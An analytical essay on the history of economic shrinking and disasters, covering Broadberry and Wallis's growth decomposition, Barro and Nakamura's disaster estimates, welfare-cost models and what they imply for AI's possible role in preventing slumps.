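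Countries that have been rich for a long time seem to have even less to gain from avoiding periods of shrinking. The 18 countries in Maddison's data lost only 0.16 percentage points of growth a year to shrinking between 1950 and 2008. But that period had no world war, so the figure probably understates the losses from very rare disasters.

### What a higher average does by itself

The split between growing and shrinking years is arithmetic, so it can't show why growth rose. Anything that raises growth in every year will move some years from just below zero to just above it, and part of the gain will therefore look like less shrinking even if nobody prevented a disaster.

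A bell curve, or normal distribution, shows how large this effect can be. Suppose yearly growth follows one with an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ. The growing contribution is then

μ × Φ(μ/σ) + σ × φ(μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point and Φ is the area to the left of that point. The shrinking contribution is whatever remains of μ. With σ at 3.5 percent, raising the average from 1 to 2.5 percent has these effects:

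| | Average of 1% | Average of 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years shrinking | 39% | 24% |
| Growing rate | 3.19 | 3.92 |
| Growing contribution | 1.95 | 2.99 |
| Shrinking contribution | −0.95 | −0.49 |

In the example, about 69 percent of the gain comes from more growing and 31 percent from less shrinking, even though the only change is that each year's growth rate is 1.5 points higher. The 18 rich countries show nearly the reverse, with 21 percent from more growing and 79 percent from less shrinking. Their growing rate also fell, while in the example it rises. A higher average alone can't produce that pattern, so the spread of growth rates must have changed too.

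In *Broadberry and Wallis*, a blog post about the study, the economist Kling suggested that a higher average growth rate and a narrower spread would be enough to explain the study's findings, with no special role for booms or slumps. One of his readers calculated that the standard deviation would have to be about 4.16 percent in 1820–70 and 2.2 percent in 1950–2008.

Those two bell curves fit the historical averages closely. They imply that economies shrank in 37 percent of years in the first period and 12 percent in the second; the actual figures were 34 and 12 percent. They also imply that less shrinking accounts for 80 percent of the rise in growth, almost exactly the share Broadberry and Wallis found.

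The fit casts doubt on the claim that less shrinking made these countries rich. If the spread had narrowed from 4.16 to 2.2 percent while average growth stayed at 1.40 percent, the loss from shrinking and the contribution from growing would both have fallen by 0.70 points, leaving average growth unchanged. Compound growth would have risen by only about 0.06 points, because of lower volatility drag. So about three-quarters of the decline in shrinking did almost nothing for long-run growth if the spread narrowed before the average rose, or about three-fifths if the average rose first.

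Broadberry and Wallis accept that narrowing the gap between good and bad years evenly around an unchanged average adds nothing to growth. They argue that the narrowing was uneven, because bad years improved much more than good years weakened. That is true, but the figures would look the same if the average had risen and the gap had narrowed evenly around it. Countries may have raised average growth by removing the causes of their slumps, or better technology may have raised growth in all years while something else made both booms and slumps milder. Historians need evidence about why slumps became rarer to choose between these explanations.

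### Why economies stopped shrinking

Broadberry and Wallis consider four immediate causes (a shift away from farming, new technology, population change and government efforts to steady the economy) and conclude that none explains much.

Farming seems the most obvious candidate, since bad weather often cut Britain's harvest by 10 or 20 percent in a single year. Agriculture's share of the British economy fell from more than 45 percent in 1381 to just over 22 percent in 1841. Broadberry and Wallis estimate the effect with a shift-share calculation, which changes each sector's share of the economy but not its growth rate. Total output grew by 0.16 percent a year between 1270 and 1348, and would have grown by 0.18 percent if farming had already shrunk to its 1841 share. In 1800–70 it grew by 2.07 percent a year, which would have been 1.74 percent with farming at its medieval share. The move out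 of farming therefore explains between 0.02 and 0.33 percentage points of a rise of about 1.9 points.

The working paper's more detailed figures suggest that the shift did more to reduce shrinking than this implies. With medieval harvests and a nineteenth-century farm share, the combined losses from the three sectors' bad years would have been 1.98 points instead of 2.73. That is about half of the total decline in those losses between the two periods, or about a third if the calculation uses nineteenth-century harvests. But the gains from good years would have fallen by almost as much, from 2.89 to 2.16 points, because a smaller farm sector also means fewer bumper harvests. Less farming made the economy steadier and left its growth almost unchanged. (The calculation adds up the sectors separately, so it ignores years in which a good result in one offset a bad result in another.)

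Broadberry and Wallis point out that a general speeding-up of technological progress should have raised the growing rate, which instead fell. They also find that British TFP growth rose by only 0.3 percentage points between 1760–80 and 1831–73, a sixth of the rise in output growth. In Holland, TFP grew by 0.64 percent a year from 1540 to 1620 and then fell by 1.04 percent a year until 1665, so early technical progress didn't protect the Dutch from later decline. Chinese ironworkers smelted with coke about 700 years before Abraham Darby did in England, but this didn't set off modern growth.

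This is good evidence that technology isn't the whole explanation, but weaker evidence that it played only a minor part, because faster technological progress could have raised average growth while another change made growth vary less.

In England, births rose and deaths fell after 1750, and the population grew rapidly just as the economy was becoming steadier. This timing contradicts the argument that economies stopped shrinking because families had fewer children. That argument draws on the theory associated with Thomas Malthus, in which income per person falls when population grows.

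Government efforts to steady the economy began too late to explain any change before the twentieth century, and they may not have worked even then. Broadberry and Wallis cite two studies of Britain between 1945 and 1974, which found that changes in taxes and spending made the economy's ups and downs larger. Those studies are about budgets, so they don't show whether deposit insurance or emergency lending by central banks did more to prevent slumps.

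Broadberry and Wallis think the deeper cause was political. They argue that in most societies through history, powerful groups kept the peace by sharing out privileges, and the law followed what they call identity rules, which apply differently depending on who someone is. For example, a merchant might have a monopoly because he was close to a minister, and his suppliers and lenders would rely on it. If the minister fell, the monopoly would become worthless, and the merchant's business could collapse even though its workers and equipment were unharmed. Under impersonal rules, which apply to everyone the same way, his contracts would survive the change of minister.

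In their VoxEU summary, Broadberry and Wallis write that identity rules resolve conflict in the short run but make societies less stable in the long run. Deals between powerful groups hold only while conditions stay within a certain range. A large enough shock breaks them, and the resulting disorder further damages the economy.

Their main evidence is a count of how political leaders gained and lost power between 1875 and 2015. They call a change irregular if it broke the accepted rules, as a coup or an assassination does. In the 18 rich countries, only 32 of 844 leaderships ended irregularly, and 15 of those were in Spain and Portugal. Elsewhere, about a quarter did (640 of 2,565). Foreign powers supported relatively few of the irregular takeovers, so most of the instability came from within.

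The contrast is large, but it doesn't establish that political stability prevents slumps. A slump can also bring down a government, and a country rich enough to satisfy most groups may have fewer coups for that reason. The evidence from middle-income countries also fits the theory poorly. When Broadberry and Wallis divided countries into eight income groups, political upheavals became rarer as income rose, but the frequency of shrinking was about the same from the third group to the seventh. Only the richest group was clearly steadier. Broadberry and Wallis acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how institutions produce economic stability, or which features of democracy matter for it.

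### How some developing countries became steadier

Andersson objects that the theory separates rich countries from poor ones but doesn't explain why Asia's economies shrank so much less than Africa's. The contrast between individual countries can be large. According to an article in The Conversation, Taiwan's income per person was about an eighth of Venezuela's in 1950 but three times Venezuela's by 2016.

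Asia's advantage came mostly from how rarely its economies shrank. Andersson calculated that African countries would have grown faster with Asia's frequency of shrinking than with Asia's depth of shrinking. He takes this as a sign that the problem is largely domestic, since severe falls are more likely to come from outside shocks. That inference is plausible but not conclusive, because a country that depends on oil or copper exports can suffer frequent falls when world prices drop.

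Andersson proposes that five "social capabilities" make a country resilient: many people can take part in the economy, production moves from farming into more complex goods, society can settle conflicts peacefully, and the state can both resist special interests and deliver public services. He doesn't test these ideas in the 2018 paper, and he says some features of good government may result from steady growth rather than cause it.

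Later studies by Andersson and his co-authors provide some evidence. Andersson, Julia and Palacio (2021) found that stronger social capabilities reduce the damage from international trade shocks in developing countries. Slumps in Latin America have become rarer since the 1980s, and *Why has economic shrinking receded in Latin America?* (Andersson, Palacio and von Borries, 2022) links this improvement to a gradual opening of political and economic life.

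Andersson, Axelsson and Palacio (2021), in *Resilience to economic shrinking in an emerging economy*, found that Indonesia's economy began to shrink less often under an authoritarian government. They credit better macroeconomic policymaking and food security. The finding is hard to reconcile with any theory that ties stability to democracy.

### What this means for AI

No one has yet shown that an invention by itself made whole economies shrink less. This counts somewhat against the idea that AI will, but the comparison is imperfect because spinning machines and coke furnaces were designed to increase production, not to predict droughts or detect outbreaks.

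The bell-curve example also shows why AI's effect would be hard to measure. If AI raised productivity but prevented no disasters, economies would still shrink less often. In the example, the higher average alone cuts the share of shrinking years from 39 to 24 percent. Treating that decline as prevention would count the same gain twice. Evidence of prevention would have to show that economies shrank less often or less severely than the higher average could explain, without an equal weakening of good years.

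The countries with the most to gain may also find it hardest to achieve that gain. The poorest countries lose more than four times as much growth to bad years as the richest do, but many of them have governments that change by force. An early warning of a poor harvest is useful only if officials can buy grain and deliver it where it's needed, and they are less likely to manage that during a coup. Indonesia's experience suggests that a country doesn't need to become a rich democracy first. Indonesia's government did need to be able to manage its finances and secure the food supply, and AI forecasts would be more useful to a government that can already do both.

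## How much growth economic disasters cost

Disasters are much rarer than the shrinking years that Broadberry and Wallis counted, and no single country has had enough of them for economists to estimate how often they happen. In the United States, for example, consumer spending per person fell by 10 percent or more only twice between 1870 and 2006, with low points in 1921 and 1933. Economists therefore have to combine data from many countries.

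### How economists came to count disasters

The first attempts came from finance. Over the long run, shares have returned about 7 percentage points a year more than short-term government bills. In 1985 the economists Mehra and Prescott argued that the ordinary ups and downs of the economy are too small to explain this gap. Thomas Rietz suggested in 1988 that the gap compensates investors for a small chance of economic collapse. Mehra and Prescott replied that he needed historical evidence of such collapses and an estimate of how likely they were (Barro and Ursúa, *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters*, 2011).

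In 2006, Robert Barro searched the twentieth-century records of 35 countries for falls in GDP per person of at least 15 percent. *Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs* (Barro 2007) summarises the results. He found 60 such disasters in 3,500 country-years, a rate of 1.7 percent a year, and the average fall was 29 percent. World War II accounted for 18 of them, the Great Depression for 16, World War I for 13, and later slumps in Latin America and Asia for 11.

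Barro had used Maddison's GDP figures, which were least reliable for the years that mattered most. Maddison assumed that Belgium's output changed in line with France's during both world wars, and he filled in the years of the Mexican Revolution with a smooth trend. Barro and Ursúa replaced many of these guesses with new estimates and added figures for consumer spending. They also lowered the threshold to 10 percent. They found 95 falls in consumption across 24 countries and 152 falls in GDP across 36. The average fall was 22 percent for consumption and 21 percent for GDP, and both kinds of fall took an average of about three and a half years to reach their low point.

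To get a yearly probability, they divided the number of disasters by the number of years in which a country was not already in one. For consumption this is 95/2,620, or 3.6 percent. The probability depends heavily on the threshold:

| Smallest fall in consumption counted | Disasters | Yearly probability | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 3.6% | 21.9% |
| 15% | 59 | 2.2% | 27.8% |
| 20% | 36 | 1.3% | 34.5% |
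| 30% | 20 | 0.7% | 43.1% |
| 40% | 11 | 0.4% | 50.6% |

Raising the threshold for a disaster from 10 to 15 percent removes more than a third of the disasters but only about a fifth of their combined size. Disaster probabilities of 2 percent and 3.6 percent can therefore describe much the same history.

### How far war dominates

Barro and Ursúa list their disasters by period and country. The next table regroups the 95 falls in consumption by cause, where they name one. The last column shows each group's share of the sum of all 95 falls.

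| Cause or period | Disasters | Average fall | Share of combined falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| World War II | 17 | 34% | 28% |
| World War I | 16 | 24% | 18% |
| Other wars and revolutions | 5 | 27% | 7% |
| Great Depression | 11 | 21% | 11% |
| Slump of 1921, possibly influenza | 6 | 17% | 5% |
| Other falls in the 1920s | 3 | 14% | 2% |
| Other falls before 1914 | 20 | 16% | 15% |
| Other falls after World War II | 17 | 18% | 15% |

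The "other wars" are the Franco-Prussian War, the Mexican Revolution, the Spanish Civil War (including a fall in Portugal) and the Korean War. Wars of all kinds account for 40 percent of the disasters and 52 percent of the combined falls. Ten of the 11 falls of 40 percent or more happened in wartime. The other was in Chile, around the military takeover of the 1970s.

These totals include countries that never fought. Consumption in the neutral Netherlands, for example, fell by 44 percent during World War I. When Barro and Ursúa count only active combatants, war accounts for 29 of the 95 disasters and 47 percent of the combined falls in consumption. On that count, the average fall is about 34 percent in wartime and 17 percent otherwise. In the GDP figures, combatants account for 40 percent of the combined falls. War's share is larger in the consumption figures partly because of military spending.

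The influenza row is the least certain because it rests on timing alone. Barro and Ursúa label the early 1920s "Flu?" in their 2011 table. The slump came soon after the First World War, which could also have caused it. British GDP fell by 19 percent to its low point in 1921, and they describe that fall as part of the war's aftermath.

The falls after World War II had various causes. Barro and Ursúa link some of them to financial trouble, such as Latin America's debt problems in the early 1980s, the Asian crisis of 1997–98 and the collapse of Argentina's currency system in 2001–02. Others followed the takeover in Chile and Finland's loss of trade with the Soviet Union. Financial crises are clearly a large part of this group, but the tables don't support an exact share.

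### How much of a fall lasts

Barro treated every fall in output from peak to trough as a permanent loss. To support this, he compared the variance of growth over 20 years with the variance over one year. The 20-year variance would be about 20 times as large if every gain and loss lasted, but only a little larger if output always returned to a fixed trend line. In the median of 19 rich countries between 1870 and 2005, it was very close to 20 times as large. The United States had the lowest ratio, at 8, so its history is a poor guide to how well other countries recover.

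This is good evidence against a return to a fixed trend, but it averages over every kind of change in output, not just disasters. François Gourio objected in 2008 that strong recoveries usually follow disasters, so a model with only permanent losses exaggerates the danger. Davis and Weinstein also found that bombed cities largely recovered.

In the same year, Cerra and Saxena reached a less hopeful conclusion from data on 190 countries between 1960 and 2001. They found no recovery after financial crises or political upheavals, and only a partial one after civil wars. Their data start after the world wars and the Depression, so they and Gourio could both be right about different disasters.

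Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues (2010), in *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, estimated the size of the recovery directly. They used Barro and Ursúa's consumption figures for 24 countries, which gave them 2,685 country-years between 1890 and 2006. Their model splits the logarithm of consumption, c, into three parts:

c = x + z + ε

Here x is potential consumption, the level to which a country's consumption will eventually return. The disaster gap, z, is how far a disaster has pushed actual consumption from that level, and ε is a temporary disturbance. Each year of a disaster brings an immediate drop in consumption, which averages 11.1 percent and later fades, and a lasting change in potential consumption, which averages −2.5 percent. About half of the disaster gap closes each year.

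A country in a disaster has an 83.5 percent chance of still being in it the next year. Disasters therefore last 1/(1 − 0.835), or about six years, on average, although the median is four. Over a six-year disaster, potential consumption falls by 6 × 0.025 = 0.15 in logs, or 14 percent. The gap between actual and potential consumption adds another 0.17, for a total fall of 0.32 in logs, or 27 percent. The gap closes within a few years, but the 0.15 fall in potential consumption is permanent.

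The historical episodes follow a similar pattern. Nakamura and colleagues identify 53 of them, with an average maximum loss of 29 percent and an average permanent loss of 14 percent, both measured against the path that consumption would have followed without the disaster. The journal version (2013) also reports that countries regained roughly half of what they lost. But the averages conceal large differences, as grouping the 53 episodes by starting date shows:

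| Start of episode | Episodes | Average maximum loss | Average permanent loss | Share of all permanent losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1913 | 3 | 18% | 3% | 1% |
| 1913–14 | 19 | 26% | 8% | 21% |
| 1930 | 9 | 26% | 17% | 21% |
| 1939–40 | 17 | 36% | 18% | 42% |
| After 1945 | 5 | 28% | 23% | 16% |

Western Europe recovered well from war. French consumption fell by 56 percent in World War II, but the permanent loss was only 7 percent. Dutch consumption fell by 55 percent, with a permanent loss of 10 percent. Asian countries did much worse. In South Korea, where the model treats World War II and the Korean War as one long disaster, consumption fell by 58 percent at the worst point, and the permanent loss was 48 percent. A few countries ended World War I with higher potential consumption than they would have had without the war.

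The five episodes after 1945, in Chile (twice), Peru, South Korea and Argentina, fit Cerra and Saxena's findings. On average, these countries regained less than a fifth of what they lost. Chile's consumption fell by 58 percent between 1972 and 1987, and nearly all of that loss was permanent. Argentina was the exception and regained almost everything it lost after 2000.

War accounts for 54 to 70 percent of the permanent losses. The range is wide because some episodes have several causes. Germany's first episode, for example, runs from 1914 to 1932 and includes a war, a hyperinflation and a depression.

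Estimates of the permanent losses from World War II depend on how we interpret the boom that followed. Nakamura and colleagues allow each country's trend growth to change in 1946 and again in 1973, so they attribute the rapid growth between those dates to a new trend rather than to recovery. For Japan, they estimate trend growth of 7.5 percent a year during the boom and 2.2 percent afterwards. They also estimate that the war permanently cost Japan 41 percent of its consumption, though about ten years of the extra growth would have made up that loss. They reasonably defend treating the boom separately by noting that no comparable boom followed World War I or the Depression. But if part of the boom was delayed recovery, their estimates of permanent losses are too large.

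### From losses to a growth rate

Nakamura and colleagues do not convert these losses into disaster drag, but their figures are enough to calculate it. The simplest way is to count episodes. There were 53 in 2,685 country-years, or 1.97 percent a year, and the average permanent loss was 14 percent:

0.0197 × 0.14 = 0.0028, or 0.28 percentage points a year

This slightly understates the cost because, as shown earlier, large losses reduce compound growth by more than their percentage size. Converting each of the 53 losses to logs before adding them gives 0.33 points.

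The second method uses the model's probabilities. In any year, there is a 3.7 percent chance that a world disaster begins, and a country not already in a disaster then has a 62.3 percent chance of being drawn in. In other years, its chance of entering a disaster alone is 0.6 percent. Together, these give a yearly entry probability of about 2.8 percent. The average permanent loss is 2.5 percent a year for about 6.06 years, or 0.151 in logs:

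0.028 × 0.151 = 0.0042, or 0.42 percentage points a year

The second figure is higher mainly because a country already in a disaster can't enter another. The 2.8 percent chance of entering a disaster applies only to normal years, while the episode count is divided by all years. On average, a country has about 36 normal years followed by six years of disaster, so it enters one every 42 years, or 2.4 percent a year. Using that rate reduces the drag to 0.36 points. Much of the remaining difference comes from using logs and from counting some disasters that ran together, such as South Korea's two wars, as one episode.

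Estimates that treat every fall as permanent are higher:

| Method | Disasters per year | Loss | Disaster drag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barro, falls of 15% or more, all permanent | 1.7% | 29% | 0.49 points |
| Barro and Ursúa, falls of 10% or more, all permanent | 3.2% | 21.9% | 0.70 points |
| Nakamura and colleagues, episode count | 2.0% | 14% | 0.28 points |
| Nakamura and colleagues, all years | 2.4% | 0.151 in logs | 0.36 points |
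| Nakamura and colleagues, normal years only | 2.8% | 0.151 in logs | 0.42 points |

The figure for Barro and Ursúa is based on their 95 disasters spread over all 2,963 country-years. If countries regain half of each fall, it drops from 0.70 to 0.35 points, which is close to the estimates based on Nakamura and colleagues. Both use almost the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

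A reasonable estimate is that disasters lowered annual growth by 0.28 to 0.42 percentage points between 1890 and 2006. Without disasters, people in these countries would have been about 15 to 23 percent richer after 50 years, which is the most AI could have added by preventing them.

### Missing countries and false disasters

Countries often stop collecting statistics during their worst years. Malaysia and Singapore have no consumption figures for most of World War II. Barro and Ursúa left both countries out because treating the missing years as normal would have made disasters look rarer. But leaving a country out also removes its disasters from the average.

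They later added China, Egypt, Russia and Turkey, which shows how much the choice of countries can matter. These four had 25 falls in GDP, about six each, compared with just over four each in the other 36 countries. Russian consumption fell by 71 percent during World War I, the revolution and the civil war, and by 58 percent in World War II. Chinese GDP fell by 50 percent between 1936 and 1946, and by 25 percent during the Great Leap Forward. The sample that Nakamura and colleagues used includes none of these four countries.

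That sample contains 17 rich countries and seven others, with none from Africa or South Asia. In Barro and Ursúa's data, the seven others had a 6 percent yearly chance of a fall of at least 10 percent, compared with 2.9 percent for the rich countries, and the falls were about as large in both groups. Disasters therefore probably reduce growth in poorer countries by more than 0.28 to 0.42 points.

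Poor data can also show disasters that never happened. Barro and Ursúa estimated early Swiss consumption from the quantities of particular goods people bought. Their estimates show falls of 14 and 16 percent in the 1880s, when Swiss GDP hardly changed. As a check, they replaced the yearly figures with a smoothed trend, which removes many measurement errors but also real falls that didn't last. This reduced the number of disasters they counted from 95 to 43.

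Historical estimates leave out kinds of disasters that haven't happened yet. For example, a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe that permanently destroys 80 percent of income would reduce long-run growth by 0.16 percentage points a year, but there would be an 89 percent chance that no such catastrophe occurred between 1890 and 2006. If none did, an estimate from those years of how much disasters reduce growth would be too low by more than a third.

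### Has the risk fallen since 1945?

Of the 53 episodes, 45 began between 1913 and 1940. If we count each episode's losses in the year it began, permanent losses came to about 0.50 points a year up to 1945 and 0.08 points from 1946 to 2006. All the losses after 1945 were in the seven countries outside the rich group. The financial crisis of 2008–09 did not change this pattern much. In *Rare Events and Long-Run Risks*, Barro and Jin studied 42 economies up to 2012 and found that the crisis was too small to count as a world disaster.

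The United States' long period without an economic disaster after the Depression could be luck. Nakamura and colleagues calculate that a randomly chosen country has a 12 percent chance of going 72 years without a disaster, and that there is a 60 percent chance that at least one of 24 countries will go 73 years without one. They conclude that this period is no evidence that the United States is safer than other countries.

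That argument works for one country but not for all the rich countries together. The last disaster in any of the 17, Spain's, ended in 1961, and no other began before the data end in 2006. Under the model's average estimates, the chance of this is about 0.2 percent, which is the 18 percent chance that no world disaster began in those 45 years multiplied by the 1 percent chance that none of the 17 had a disaster of its own. But if a country's risk of having a disaster alone is 0.3 percent a year instead of the estimated 0.6, which is within the margin of error, that 1 percent rises to 10 percent.

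So luck could explain the absence of world disasters, but it is a weaker explanation for the absence of national ones. Rich countries have probably become better at avoiding crises of their own. This reduces their expected losses only modestly, because world disasters account for about four-fifths of the drag in the model. A rich country with no risk of a disaster of its own would still have a drag of 0.35 points in normal years (0.037 × 0.623 × 0.151), compared with 0.42.

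It would be much lower only if world wars and global depressions had also become less likely. The data contain just three clear cases, the two world wars and the Great Depression, so the 3.7 percent probability has a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Lowering or raising the probability by that much changes the 0.35 points to 0.20 or 0.50.

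## What people would pay to be rid of disasters

Faster productivity growth could outweigh a disaster drag of 0.28 to 0.42 percentage points a year. But losing a dollar hurts more in a famine than in a boom, and growth rates don't reflect that difference. Economists therefore also estimate the welfare cost of a risk, the share of consumption people would give up every year to be rid of it.

A 1-in-5 chance of losing 5 percent of this year's consumption and a 1-in-50 chance of losing half of it both carry an average loss of 1 percent. The second risk is worse because someone who loses half has to give up things that matter much more. Economists measure this effect with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. If a person's consumption halves, an extra dollar becomes 2^γ times as valuable to them, or 16 times with a γ of 4. With that γ, people would pay 1.1 percent of their consumption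 to avoid the first risk and 4.3 percent to avoid the second.

### Why ordinary ups and downs look cheap

In 1987 the economist Robert Lucas estimated what Americans would pay for perfectly smooth consumption. He assumed that consumption followed a steady trend and strayed from it only briefly, by amounts that fit a bell curve. The welfare cost is then approximately

½ × γ × σ²

In this formula, σ measures how far consumption strays from its trend, not how much yearly growth varies. The cost depends on the square of σ because good and bad years of equal size nearly cancel out, with the bad year hurting only slightly more than the good year helps.

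If consumption typically strays 3 percent from its trend and γ is 1, the cost is 0.5 × 0.03² = 0.00045 of consumption. Someone who spends $40,000 a year would pay $18 a year to be rid of the swings. With a γ of 4, they would pay $72. *Disasters Everywhere* (Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, 2022) reports that Lucas's own estimate for the postwar United States was less than a tenth of a percent of consumption. He concluded that governments had little to gain from smoothing the business cycle any further.

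Much of this result comes from treating the swings as temporary. Barro (2006), in *On the Welfare Costs of Consumption Uncertainty*, assumes that they permanently change the level of output. This multiplies the cost by roughly the ratio of the value of all future consumption to this year's consumption, which is about 20 in his model. With a γ of 4 and a yearly growth volatility of 2 percent, the cost is 0.5 × 4 × 0.02² × 20, or 1.6 percent of consumption. This is far more than Lucas found, but still modest.

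### How disasters reach 20 percent

Adding disasters changes the answer much more. Using his record of 60 disasters, Barro calculated that people would give up as much as 20 percent of GDP every year to remove them, compared with about 1.5 percent to remove ordinary fluctuations. His detailed results depend heavily on risk aversion:

| Risk aversion (γ) | Cost of ordinary fluctuations | Cost of disasters | Predicted extra return on shares |
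|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 4.6% | 0.3 points |
| 3 | 1.1% | 11.8% | 2.6 points |
| 3.5 | 1.3% | 16.1% | 3.9 points |
| 4 | 1.65% | 24.0% | 5.9 points |

These figures hold average growth fixed, so they measure only what people would pay for greater certainty. In Barro's data, disasters also lower growth by half a percentage point a year, and counting that loss raises the 24.0 percent to 32.5 percent.

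With some algebra, Barro's formulas also give the amount of extra yearly growth that people would value as much as an end to disasters:

p × [average of (1 − b)^(1 − γ) − 1] / (γ − 1)

As before, p is the yearly probability of a disaster and b is its permanent loss. As γ approaches 1, the expression becomes the exact disaster drag. Higher values of γ give more weight to the largest losses. With a γ of 4, the average of (1 − b)⁻³ across Barro's disasters is 4.05, so the expression equals 0.017 × 3.05/3, or 1.7 points a year. In his model, people would value an end to disasters at more than three times its effect on growth.

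Barro prefers a γ of 3 to 4 because lower values can't explain the high return on shares. Part of the 7-point gap between returns on shares and government bills reflects company borrowing, which makes shares riskier, so he aims for a gap of 4 to 6 points. With a γ of 1, his model produces almost no gap. He argues that a model that can't explain how investors price risk is a poor guide to what people would pay to remove it. A lower γ also doesn't make the welfare cost of disasters small if the model still has to fit share returns. With a γ of 3, matching the 5.9-point gap requires a disaster probability of 4.1 percent a year, and the welfare cost rises to 60 percent.

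The 20 percent also depends on every loss being permanent. Barro notes that a uniform loss of about 40 percent has roughly the same effect in his model as the actual mix of disasters. Putting that loss into his formula, with a γ of 4 and average growth held fixed, gives a welfare cost of about 26 percent. If countries regain half of each loss, as Nakamura and colleagues found they typically do, the permanent loss is 20 percent and the welfare cost falls to about 5 percent. The 5 percent leaves out the hardship before the recovery, which would raise it somewhat.

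Halving the loss from each disaster cuts the amount people would pay by about four-fifths, because the worst losses matter so much. But it also reduces the predicted extra return on shares from 4.7 percentage points to less than 1. If countries do recover from disasters, then either people are even more averse to risk than Barro assumes or something other than disasters explains much of this extra return. In the second case, the estimate of 20 percent is probably much too high.

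### Recessions that leave lasting damage

Jordà and colleagues argue that Lucas underestimated the cost of ordinary recessions because many of them resemble small disasters. They studied consumption in 17 rich countries since 1870, leaving out the world wars and their aftermath. Very large changes in growth were much more common than they would be under a bell curve, a pattern statisticians call fat tails.

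They also compared what happened after recessions with what would have happened if yearly growth had followed a bell curve, with each year independent of the last. In that case, a recession would still have lowered consumption, but growth would then have returned to its average. In the data, slow growth lasted longer. Ten years after a recession began, consumption was 3.8 percent lower than it would have been under the bell curve. The shortfall was 2.3 percent after ordinary recessions and 7 percent after those with a financial crisis.

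Jordà and colleagues then simulated an economy with recessions like these and a γ of 4. If a quarter of recessions involved financial crises, which is the historical average, people in it would give up 12 percent of consumption to avoid all fluctuations. They would give up 9 percent if none did and 15 percent if half did, the share since 1985. With bell-curve fluctuations alone, they would give up only about 1 percent.

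Much of the 12 percent comes from faster growth rather than greater certainty. The typical country had a recession about once every six years, and in the simulation each one permanently lowers consumption by about 5 percent on average. Removing those losses adds around 0.8 percentage points to yearly growth, which by a rough calculation accounts for about 7 of the 12 percentage points. The simulation assumes that good years would be just as good without recessions, so, like Andersson's estimate for Africa, it may count rebounds as lasting gains.

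Jordà and colleagues also lowered their estimate from about 15 percent in an earlier draft to between 5 and 12 percent in the published article. Even the low end is more than 50 times Lucas's figure.

### Reading the price of safety off the stock market

Barro took the frequency of disasters from history and used share returns to choose a value for risk aversion. Pindyck and Wang (2009), in *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes*, estimated both from share returns, because some of the catastrophes that worry people most, such as nuclear terrorism, have never happened. They measured how widely American share returns varied between 1947 and 2008, how lopsided they were and how often they were extreme. From these they estimated how often investors seemed to expect sudden losses of capital, which in their model includes skills and know-how as well as machines and buildings.

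In their results, a shock arrives about every 1.4 years and destroys 4 percent of capital on average. Most shocks are therefore minor, but there is a 1.7 percent chance each year of one that destroys at least 15 percent. Pindyck and Wang then calculated the highest permanent tax on consumption that people would accept if the money could limit the damage from any one shock:

| Largest loss still possible | Highest acceptable tax |
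|---|---|
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 2.4% |
| 15% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| None | 52% |

These figures are the most that people would pay for protection, not estimates of what it would cost. Pindyck and Wang also model all losses as permanent, and they acknowledge that allowing for recovery would lower the figures.

In the table, limiting losses to 25 percent is worth less than 1 percent of consumption because larger losses are extremely rare in the model. The model gives a shock that destroys at least 30 percent of capital a yearly probability of about 0.02 percent, whereas Barro and Ursúa found that consumption falls of that size began in 0.7 percent of years. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since historical falls often built up over several years. But the gap suggests that share returns from six calm decades in one country provide little information about the worst events.

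Using the same method, Pindyck and Wang found that people would accept a tax of 44 percent to remove ordinary fluctuations, far more than the 1.5 percent of GDP in Barro's study. Their figure is higher mainly because they measured these fluctuations by the volatility of share returns, 13.5 percent a year, instead of the volatility of consumption, which is about 2 percent. Share prices swing much more than most people's spending does, so the 44 percent is hard to believe as a measure of what households lose.

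Other explanations for the return on shares would weaken its link to disasters. Pindyck and Wang cite work by Martin Weitzman, who showed that investors might demand this return because they don't know how risky shares are. Barro discusses a theory by Bansal and Yaron in which investors fear lasting changes in the growth rate, but he doubts that it can be the main explanation because it requires a γ of about 10. Raj Chetty argued from evidence on how people adjust their working hours that γ must be below 2, which would mean people would pay much less to be rid of disasters than Barro estimates. Barro replies that this limit doesn't apply in models like his, which separate people's dislike of risk from their willingness to postpone spending.

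Share prices also reflect the views of people who trade shares, whose wealth and fears may differ from everyone else's. And they can supply only half of the comparison. Nobody trades shares in a world without disasters, so the value of shares in that world has to come from a model, as Barro acknowledges.

### Why the largest catastrophe may not come first

Estimates of this kind usually consider either one risk at a time or all risks together. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that judging several large catastrophes separately can lead to the wrong choice.

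In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen, and each will halve consumption. With a γ of 2, people would give up 40 percent of consumption, now and later, to avert one of them. They would give up only 60 percent, rather than 80, to avert both, because each further sacrifice hurts more when they have already given up some consumption. If averting each catastrophe costs 35 percent of consumption, each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but people are best off averting just one.

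Their second example has three catastrophes. Averting the first costs a third of consumption, and people would pay up to half. Averting either of the others costs a fifth, and people would pay up to three-eighths. To compare the options, Martin and Pindyck convert costs and benefits into units of well-being. With a γ of 2, the benefits are 1 for the first catastrophe and 0.6 for each of the others. Paying for the first divides well-being by 1.5, and paying for either of the others divides it by 1.25. Benefits add up, but costs multiply:

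| Catastrophes averted | Calculation | Equivalent rise in consumption |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 2 / 1.5 | 33% |
| Second only | 1.6 / 1.25 | 28% |
| First and second | 2.6 / (1.5 × 1.25) | 39% |
| Second and third | 2.2 / (1.25 × 1.25) | 41% |
| All three | 3.2 / (1.5 × 1.25 × 1.25) | 37% |

If people can avert only one catastrophe, the first is the best choice. But the best combination to avert does not include it, so a government that starts by averting the first and then looks for the next-best project will never reach that combination.

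Martin and Pindyck also applied their method to seven real dangers, using figures they describe as rough. With a γ of 2, people would give up 34 percent of consumption to avert all seven, although the amounts they would give up to avert each one alone add up to 46 percent. The best choice is to avert five and accept the risk of earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With a γ of 4, averting a climate catastrophe is worthwhile, but averting bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes is not. A very deadly virus is worth averting in both cases.

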